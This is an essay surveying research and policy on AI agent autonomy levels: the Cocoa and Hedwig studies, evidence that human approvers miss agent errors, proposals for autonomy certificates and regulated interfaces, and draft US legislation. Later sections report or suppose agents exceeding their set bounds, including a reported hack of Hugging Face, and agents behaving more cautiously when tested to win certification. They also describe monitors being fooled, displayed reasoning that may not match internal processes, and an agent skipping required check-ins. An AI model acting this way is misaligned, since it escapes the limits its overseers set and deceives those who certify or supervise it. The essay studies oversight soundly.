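In *Cocoa*, Feng, Pu and colleagues (2024) built a level 2 agent for scientific researchers. They first interviewed nine PhD students, who wanted help finding and understanding papers but preferred to do the higher-level reasoning themselves.

Cocoa works inside a document editor. A researcher highlights a question in their notes, and the agent proposes several plans. The researcher picks one, edits its steps and assigns each step to the agent or to themselves. They can run the whole plan at once or step by step and correct intermediate results, for example by removing an irrelevant paper before the agent summarizes the rest. If an edit makes later steps pointless, the agent replaces them.

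The team compared Cocoa with a chat interface in a study of 16 researchers, who worked on unfinished tasks from their own projects. Both systems used the same GPT-4o-based agent and literature search tools. Only the interface differed, so the study illustrates the essay's claim fairly directly. Participants found Cocoa easier to steer, with a median rating of 4 out of 5 against 3 for chat, and nobody rated it less steerable than chat. They also spent less of the session passively inspecting output (33.6% against 54.1%). Ease of use and the usefulness of the results didn't differ significantly.

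So people had more control with no clear increase in effort, but there is no evidence that their results were better. It's also hard to say which feature helped. A chat interface that showed an editable plan before starting might have done nearly as well.

People did not always use the control Cocoa gave them. In the lab, most participants assigned every step to the agent, including steps Cocoa had reserved for them. Some were curious about what it could do, and others felt short of time. Seven of them then used Cocoa for a week on their own research and kept more steps for themselves, such as running experiments and working out the core idea. One often kept the last step because it held the project's main innovation: "no one has [done it] before so I don't trust the agent."

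A level 2 design therefore lets users collaborate, but how much they do so depends on the task, their available time and their trust in the agent. Commercial agents may show a similar gap between design and use. The AI Agent Index, which covers 30 prominent agents, rates enterprise agents at levels 1 to 2 while customers are designing them and at levels 3 to 5 once deployed. The Index relies on public information and correspondence with developers, and its levels may not match the essay's exactly.

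### Hedwig and shifting autonomy

Cocoa's users decide who does each step. Hedwig (Shukla, Feng and Wang, 2026) is a coding agent meant to learn how much supervision its user prefers.

The team first surveyed 21 software engineers, nearly all with at least eight years of programming experience. Thirteen worried about subtle bugs that pass review, and 12 about losing their own understanding of the code. Still, 11 preferred the agent to check in at key milestones rather than constantly, and two only when something risky or unexpected happened.

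Hedwig handles strict rules and preferences separately. If a programmer forbids changes to a folder, the software around the model enforces the ban whatever the model outputs. Hedwig adds preferences, such as reusing existing code where possible, to the model's instructions when they are relevant.

For other actions, a small statistical model estimates whether the programmer would approve. It uses 13 features, including the size of the change, whether it affects security and how often the programmer has approved or denied similar changes. In the team's demonstration, Hedwig went ahead silently if the model's score was above 0.90. Between 0.20 and 0.90, it went ahead but flagged the action for later inspection, and below 0.20 it stopped to ask. Each decision by the programmer updates the model. Programmers can also withdraw trust from one area without resetting the rest.

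Shukla and colleagues tested Hedwig on two small tasks with 11 changes to files. They gave it the invented history of either a cautious or a permissive programmer, and gave Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, written instructions to the same effect. For the cautious programmer, another model judged that four changes needed a check-in. Hedwig asked about all four and two others, while Claude Code asked about only two of the four, even though its instructions covered the ones it missed. For the permissive programmer, no check-ins were necessary, and Claude Code made none while Hedwig made four.

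This is weak evidence that Hedwig learns what people want. No real programmers took part, each condition ran once, and four unnecessary questions in 11 changes could annoy a permissive user. It's better evidence for enforcing important rules outside the model, since Claude Code failed to ask about some changes even though it had written instructions to do so.

Hedwig's behavior spans more than one level. The programmer is a consultant when Hedwig asks which of two designs they prefer, and an approver when it asks permission to change a file. Hedwig may also read a familiar file without asking. Level 4 lets users set the conditions for approval, and Hedwig could be said to learn those conditions from experience. But classifying it as a level 4 agent would leave out the consultations and obscure the most important change, which is how many actions still need approval.

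The five levels would work better here as ratings for particular kinds of action at a particular time, though one could also state the highest level the agent as a whole can reach. The idea that the developer chooses the level also fits Hedwig only partly. Its makers chose the features and how the agent learns, but after that its autonomy depends on what each user approves.

### Do approvers catch mistakes?

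Both Hedwig and level 4 agents depend on people making real decisions when an agent asks for approval. Two studies from 2026 give reasons to doubt that people will do this, although neither tested approval requests directly.

Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers who used coding agents, 12 of them at one large technology company. The developers rarely watched an agent while it worked. When they reviewed the result, many took shortcuts: they assumed the agent had followed its plan, treated passing tests as proof that the code was correct, skimmed, or trusted the agent on subjects they didn't know. Not everyone took shortcuts, and one developer said, "I read every single line. I approve every single line."

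These habits may have been sensible, because the developers put a lot of effort into planning and often gave agents small, easily checked tasks. But the interviews took place in July and August 2025. Agents now take on much longer tasks, for which a quick look is less likely to be enough.

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) measured how well people find an agent's errors. Twelve employees of a large technology company used Magentic-UI, an agent that operates a web browser and asks for approval before irreversible actions. One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes, and 10 of 12 attempts ended with a wrong answer. On another task, according to the agent's log, it had put three items in a shopping cart. The participant believed the log, but the cart contained two.

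The researchers then designed a display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Twelve people found errors faster with the display, but their accuracy did not meaningfully change. When they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right.

An approver at level 4 probably has a harder job than these participants, because the agent contacts the approver only occasionally and the approver may not have followed its work. I expect approval to work best when the request contains everything the person needs, such as the amount and recipient of a payment. It is likely to work much worse when the person has to approve an hour of the agent's research or a large change to a program with one click.

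Careless approvals could be a particular problem for Hedwig because approvals lead it to ask less often. It also records how carefully programmers review changes, which might help it distinguish considered approvals from reflexive ones. The team plans a user study that would measure, among other things, how much effort people put into checking the agent's work and whether they rely on it appropriately.

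## Certificates, regulated interfaces and what they leave to technical alignment

A developer who designs an agent to ask before acting can drop that requirement in the next release, and people outside the company may not notice. Feng and his co-authors have made two proposals that would give outsiders some say. Their essay on autonomy levels suggests that independent bodies certify how autonomously an agent may operate, and a later paper suggests that regulators require certain controls and displays in agents' user interfaces.

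### What a certificate would cover

An autonomy certificate would state the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may operate in a given environment. It would apply to a specific combination of model, prompts and tools, since changing any of them can alter how the agent interacts with its user. The developer would keep the certificate with the agent's metadata, where other developers and agents could read it.

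To apply, the developer would submit a working copy of the agent for private testing, along with an "autonomy case". This is modeled on a safety case, an evidence-based argument that a system is safe in a given setting. A safety case sets objectives, argues that the system meets them, presents the evidence and defines the scope within which the argument holds. An autonomy case would have the same parts, but it would only have to show that the agent stays at or below a certain level of autonomy. For a level 3 research agent, the evidence might include logs of the agent consulting its user before settling on a plan. The developer could then cite this result in a safety case to argue that the agent is safe for high-stakes work because it asks for advice first.

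The certifier would run its own tests and either issue the certificate or ask for a revised agent or case. Feng and colleagues suggest that the certifier could be a government body such as the UK AI Security Institute, a nonprofit evaluator such as METR, or a company. They don't discuss who would pay, which could matter a great deal if the certifier is a company that depends on developers' fees.

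Certificates could also help people who combine agents from different developers. In a team of level 1 agents, every agent would wait for instructions, while a team of level 5 agents might communicate so little that nobody could steer or debug it.

### One click between level 4 and level 5

Feng and colleagues also think certificates could improve AI companies' safety frameworks, the documents in which companies set out what precautions they will take as their models become more dangerous. The essay cites Anthropic's 2024 Responsible Scaling Policy and Google DeepMind's 2025 Frontier Safety Framework, which both used a model's ability to complete certain multi-step tasks on its own as a threshold for risk.

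Suppose the task is to earn revenue. A level 5 agent succeeds alone, while a level 4 agent fails because it stops to ask for permission. A pass-or-fail test would rate the level 4 agent as safer. But if its user can get it to earn the money by clicking "approve" once, the two agents pose about the same risk.

This is a good criticism of the tests, but it also weakens the case for certificates. If one click removes most of the difference between the levels, capping an agent at level 4 gives little protection against a user who wants the dangerous outcome or who clicks without reading. The cap helps more when the agent is about to do something its user would refuse. Certificates would therefore probably do more to prevent accidents than deliberate misuse.

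Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026), who work for ExxonMobil companies, raise a different objection in *Separating Capability from Permission*. They point out that the five levels come with no method for assessing what an agent can do or what harm it could cause. In their framework, a company first rates the agent's capability, which sets a ceiling on its autonomy, and then lowers the permitted autonomy until the risk is acceptable. Much depends on whether people can undo the agent's actions, as they can with a coding agent's changes to a repository but not with a command to an industrial chemical process. However, the company makes these judgments about its own agents, so the framework lacks the outside check that a certificate would provide.

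Certifying a whole agent at one level may also be a mistake. *Delegation Rights* (2026) proposes certifying agents task by task, with stricter standards for actions that are irreversible or involve significant money. An agent permitted to compare products would not automatically be permitted to pay for one. This would suit an agent like Hedwig, which asks about some actions and not others.

The autonomy levels have been adopted more quickly than the certificates. For example, *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) uses all five levels to help organizations sort their own agents by risk. No organization appears to have issued an autonomy certificate.

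### Keeping certificates current

A certificate would lapse when the agent or its environment changed enough to affect how the agent behaves toward the user. A new tool for editing databases, for instance, creates new situations in which the agent should ask for approval. The developer would then have to reapply, although Feng and colleagues would allow a faster review for minor updates.

Read strictly, this could apply to every edited prompt. Developers change prompts and models often, and many rent their model from another company that updates it on its own schedule. A month-long review could easily finish after the agent has changed again. Most renewals would therefore have to take the faster route, and somebody would have to decide which updates are minor. Switching to a new model is hard to call a minor update, because in many agents the model determines when the agent consults the user.

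Agents should be easier to recertify when software outside the model enforces their rules. If that software blocks every payment until the user approves it, a new model won't normally change this, and a certifier could quickly check that the block still works. Faster certificate renewal for such agents would also give developers a reason to build them.

*Soei* (2026) offers an alternative for coding agents. An agent earns a level of autonomy for each class of task and automatically loses it if repeated tests or evidence from real use show that its results have worsened too much, for example after a model upgrade. This could keep pace with updates because nobody has to apply for anything. But the tests mostly check whether evidence supports the agent's claims about its work, so an agent could do well on them while consulting its user less than before.

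The essay on autonomy levels doesn't address what should happen to an agent that is already working when its certificate lapses. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026), which describes a similar license for agents, lists this as an unsolved problem, along with emergency revocation and the conditions that should trigger a new review.

*AI AGENT Act of 2026* (Warner, 2026), a discussion draft of a US Senate bill, would let companies launch consumer agents before anyone else has checked their compliance. Companies would register with the Federal Trade Commission, which could let them attest to their own compliance. The commission or an independent certifier would then have 180 days to evaluate the registration. Certifiers would also carry out periodic assessments, and none could get most of its revenue from a single agent provider or large platform. This avoids a queue before launch,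 but the public might have to rely on the provider's own attestation for up to half a year. The certification would cover duties such as privacy and care, not the agent's level of autonomy.

### Regulating what the user sees

Most proposals for governing agents target the model, the software around it or shared infrastructure such as agent IDs. Users rarely see any of these. *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance* (Feng, Kim and colleagues, 2025) proposes regulating the interface as well.

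They examined 22 systems from research papers, commercial products and open-source projects, including Claude Code, OpenAI's Operator and the group's own Cocoa. Each system had to be interactive, work in several steps and use tools or take actions. Three of the authors divided up the systems, collected screenshots of individual interface elements and grouped them by function. This produced six design patterns:

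| Pattern | Promise | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Visible thoughts, plans and actions | Users can follow the agent's steps and notice unsafe behavior. | The reasoning on display may not be what drives the agent, and too much detail overwhelms people. |
| Control transfer | Users can pause the agent or take over its work. | A pause can leave an action half finished, and the system needs a safe way to complete or undo it. |
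| Watch mode | On sensitive pages, such as a bank's, the user has to supervise and the agent collects less information. | The agent may not recognize a sensitive page. Frequent interruptions are annoying, and people can watch without paying attention. |
| Custom rules | Users decide which actions need their approval. | Rules can be ambiguous or malicious, and an agent may nudge people to approve. |
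| Editable memory | Users can correct or delete what the agent has inferred about them. | Developers can bury the controls deep in a settings menu. |
| Sandboxes with a health display | Users can see that the agent works in an isolated environment and whether the isolation is holding. | Poor measurements could make a broken sandbox look healthy. |

The main argument for regulating these interface elements is that they require changes to the underlying agent. A pause button works only if the agent can stop between steps and keep track of unfinished actions. An editable memory must be readable by people, and the agent must stop using whatever they delete. A regulator could require that these features work and let the developer decide how to build them.

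This has precedents. Senders of marketing emails in the United States, Britain, the European Union and Canada must give people a way to unsubscribe. American and European accessibility laws require interfaces that people with visual and motor impairments can use, and privacy laws in the EU and California require controls for consent or opting out.

Some of these rules are harder to check than others. Anyone can click "unsubscribe" and see whether the emails stop, but a user can't test an agent's displayed reasoning this way. Many websites designed their consent banners to steer people toward agreeing, and an agent's approval screen could do the same, with a large button for "yes" and a small link for everything else. Feng and colleagues advise regulators to learn from such "dark patterns", work with designers and test a rule's effects on real users. They also want evaluators such as METR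 and the government safety institutes to develop tests of whether a required element works as expected.

Feng and colleagues also recommend starting with the elements that developers have least reason to build. Many developers already show an agent's plans because this makes a product easier to use, so a rule would mainly stop them from removing the feature later. Few show the health of the sandbox, such as its age or any sign that the agent's activity has leaked out, so this display would take priority.

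The reasoning about incentives is sound, but the timing is difficult. The paper acknowledges that the choice of measurements is still open, so if regulators required the display now, developers might produce exactly the misleading indicators it warns about. Regulators would probably do better to start by requiring developers to monitor their sandboxes and report failures, and to add a display for users once the measurements are reliable. They could require a working pause button now.

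### Which of these elements the law requires

The closest existing rule, in the EU AI Act, predates the proposal. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes how the Act calls for human overseers of high-risk systems who can watch for anomalies, interpret outputs, intervene and override the system. Article 14 also mentions interface tools for this purpose and a stop button or something similar. But the Act classifies systems as high-risk according to their intended use in particular contexts. *Designing Loyalty* (Genasci Smith, Wu and King, 2026) argues that this approach doesn't adequately cover agents that have continuing access to people's data and make decisions that users can't see or reverse.

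Warner's draft has provisions similar to two of the six patterns. It would give users an easy way to revoke an agent's authority, and it would require agents to keep real-time records of their actions and provide them on request. The draft doesn't require a pause button, an editable memory or a sandbox display. Warner introduced the bill on July 21, 2026 as S. 5051, and it was pending in the Senate Commerce Committee when the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) described it.

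Technical standards are developing in another direction. The US standards agency NIST started an initiative on AI agents in February 2026, and in its first paper it asks how to extend existing identity and authentication standards to agents. Users would mostly not see this infrastructure.

### Where both proposals depend on technical alignment

Certificates and interface rules both depend on the agent staying within its design and displaying accurate information. A certifier can only judge the behavior it observes, so an agent that acts more cautiously when it recognizes a test could earn a certificate for an autonomy level that it exceeds in use.

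Feng and colleagues acknowledge part of this problem. In the interface paper, they note that the benefits of visible reasoning depend on whether it matches the agent's internal processes. In the essay, they also warn about misaligned agents and inattentive approvers, but they leave open how to prevent the problem.

A sandbox display can show only what the monitoring behind it detects. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that OpenAI agents acted outside the bounds set for them in July 2026. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI did not learn of the resulting breach at another company until a week later.

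Some controls depend less than others on the agent's good behavior. Pauses and action logs run by software outside the model should work whatever the agent is trying to do, as long as it can't tamper with that software. But the model itself produces the displayed reasoning and, in many agents, decides whether to consult the user. A regulator who doubts that agents are well aligned should therefore rely more on enforced pauses and independent logs than on displays of reasoning.

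The reasoning is still worth reading. A METR progress report (2026) found that the most advanced models relied on written reasoning for hard tasks, so monitoring it is likely to work. Real monitoring systems caught many harmful actions, though they varied in quality and could be disabled or fooled. A busy user glancing at a side panel will probably catch less than these dedicated systems did.

Interfaces may also affect alignment. Mitchell and colleagues argue that long use of agents wears down the attention and skill that people need to supervise them. If developers train agents on users' approvals, the training may reward confident summaries and easily skimmed plans, because tired people approve those. The position paper raises this feedback loop as a possibility and does not measure it, but the possibility gives alignment researchers a reason to consider how approval screens are designed.

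Mitchell and colleagues suggest, as one remedy in that paper, planting known errors in an agent's output to see whether the supervisor catches them. This could improve certificates too. A certifier could run the same test with a level 4 agent and a group of typical users, to learn whether people notice a bad request as well as whether the agent makes one.

### What a well-aligned agent leaves open

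Even if technical alignment succeeded and agents reliably did what their makers intended, somebody would still have to decide whose intentions count. Genasci Smith and colleagues give the example of Amazon's shopping agent. Amazon doesn't tell users how the agent weighs Amazon's own products against alternatives, or whether advertising relationships affect its recommendations. If the agent did favor Amazon, it might be doing exactly what Amazon intended.

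Better displays would help only partly, because people have limited time and can't evaluate an option that the agent never showed them. Genasci Smith and colleagues therefore want the law to impose a duty of loyalty in high-stakes consumer settings such as finance and health care. The duty would fall on developers and deployers, since an agent isn't a legal person and has no money to pay damages. They also want the law to require companies to get the user's consent before certain high-stakes actions, which would in effect cap autonomy at about level 4 for those actions without a certificate.

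Mitchell and colleagues reply directly to the view that alignment will make human oversight obsolete. They consider perfect agents unrealistic, partly because a system flexible enough to serve many users will face conflicting needs. Feng studies who writes a model's rules for a similar reason.

Feng's group set out its own role at a CHI 2025 workshop in Yokohama, which he organized with Rock Yuren Pang, Zhang and six others. The workshop proposal, *Sociotechnical AI Governance*, calls technical governance valuable but "by no means sufficient on its own". Technical governance here means the governance of data, algorithms, computing power and deployment infrastructure, which differs from technical alignment. But the argument applies to both, because the people, workflows and organizations around a system also determine what it does in practice.

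The organizers named four challenges for researchers in human-computer interaction: anticipating the most important risks, identifying where to focus and who should lead, designing interventions, and evaluating whether they work. Certificates and interface rules contribute to the design of interventions. Neither paper reports a trial with regulators or users, so both proposals still need to be evaluated.

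Policymakers may also need persuading. *Regulating AI* (Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues, 2026), which workshop organizer Katharina Reinecke co-authored, studied the 18 reports published by US state AI committees. The committees emphasized benefits over risks and tended to treat each risk in isolation instead of considering how technology and social conditions together produce it.

Liability is unsettled even when agents behave well. Davis Wright Tremaine gives the example of a user who asks an agent to "book a good hotel in New York" and gets a much more expensive room than expected. The agent may have followed the vague instruction in good faith, shown its plan and hidden nothing. S. 5051 would not settle whether the user, the hotel, the booking platform or the agent's provider should bear the cost.
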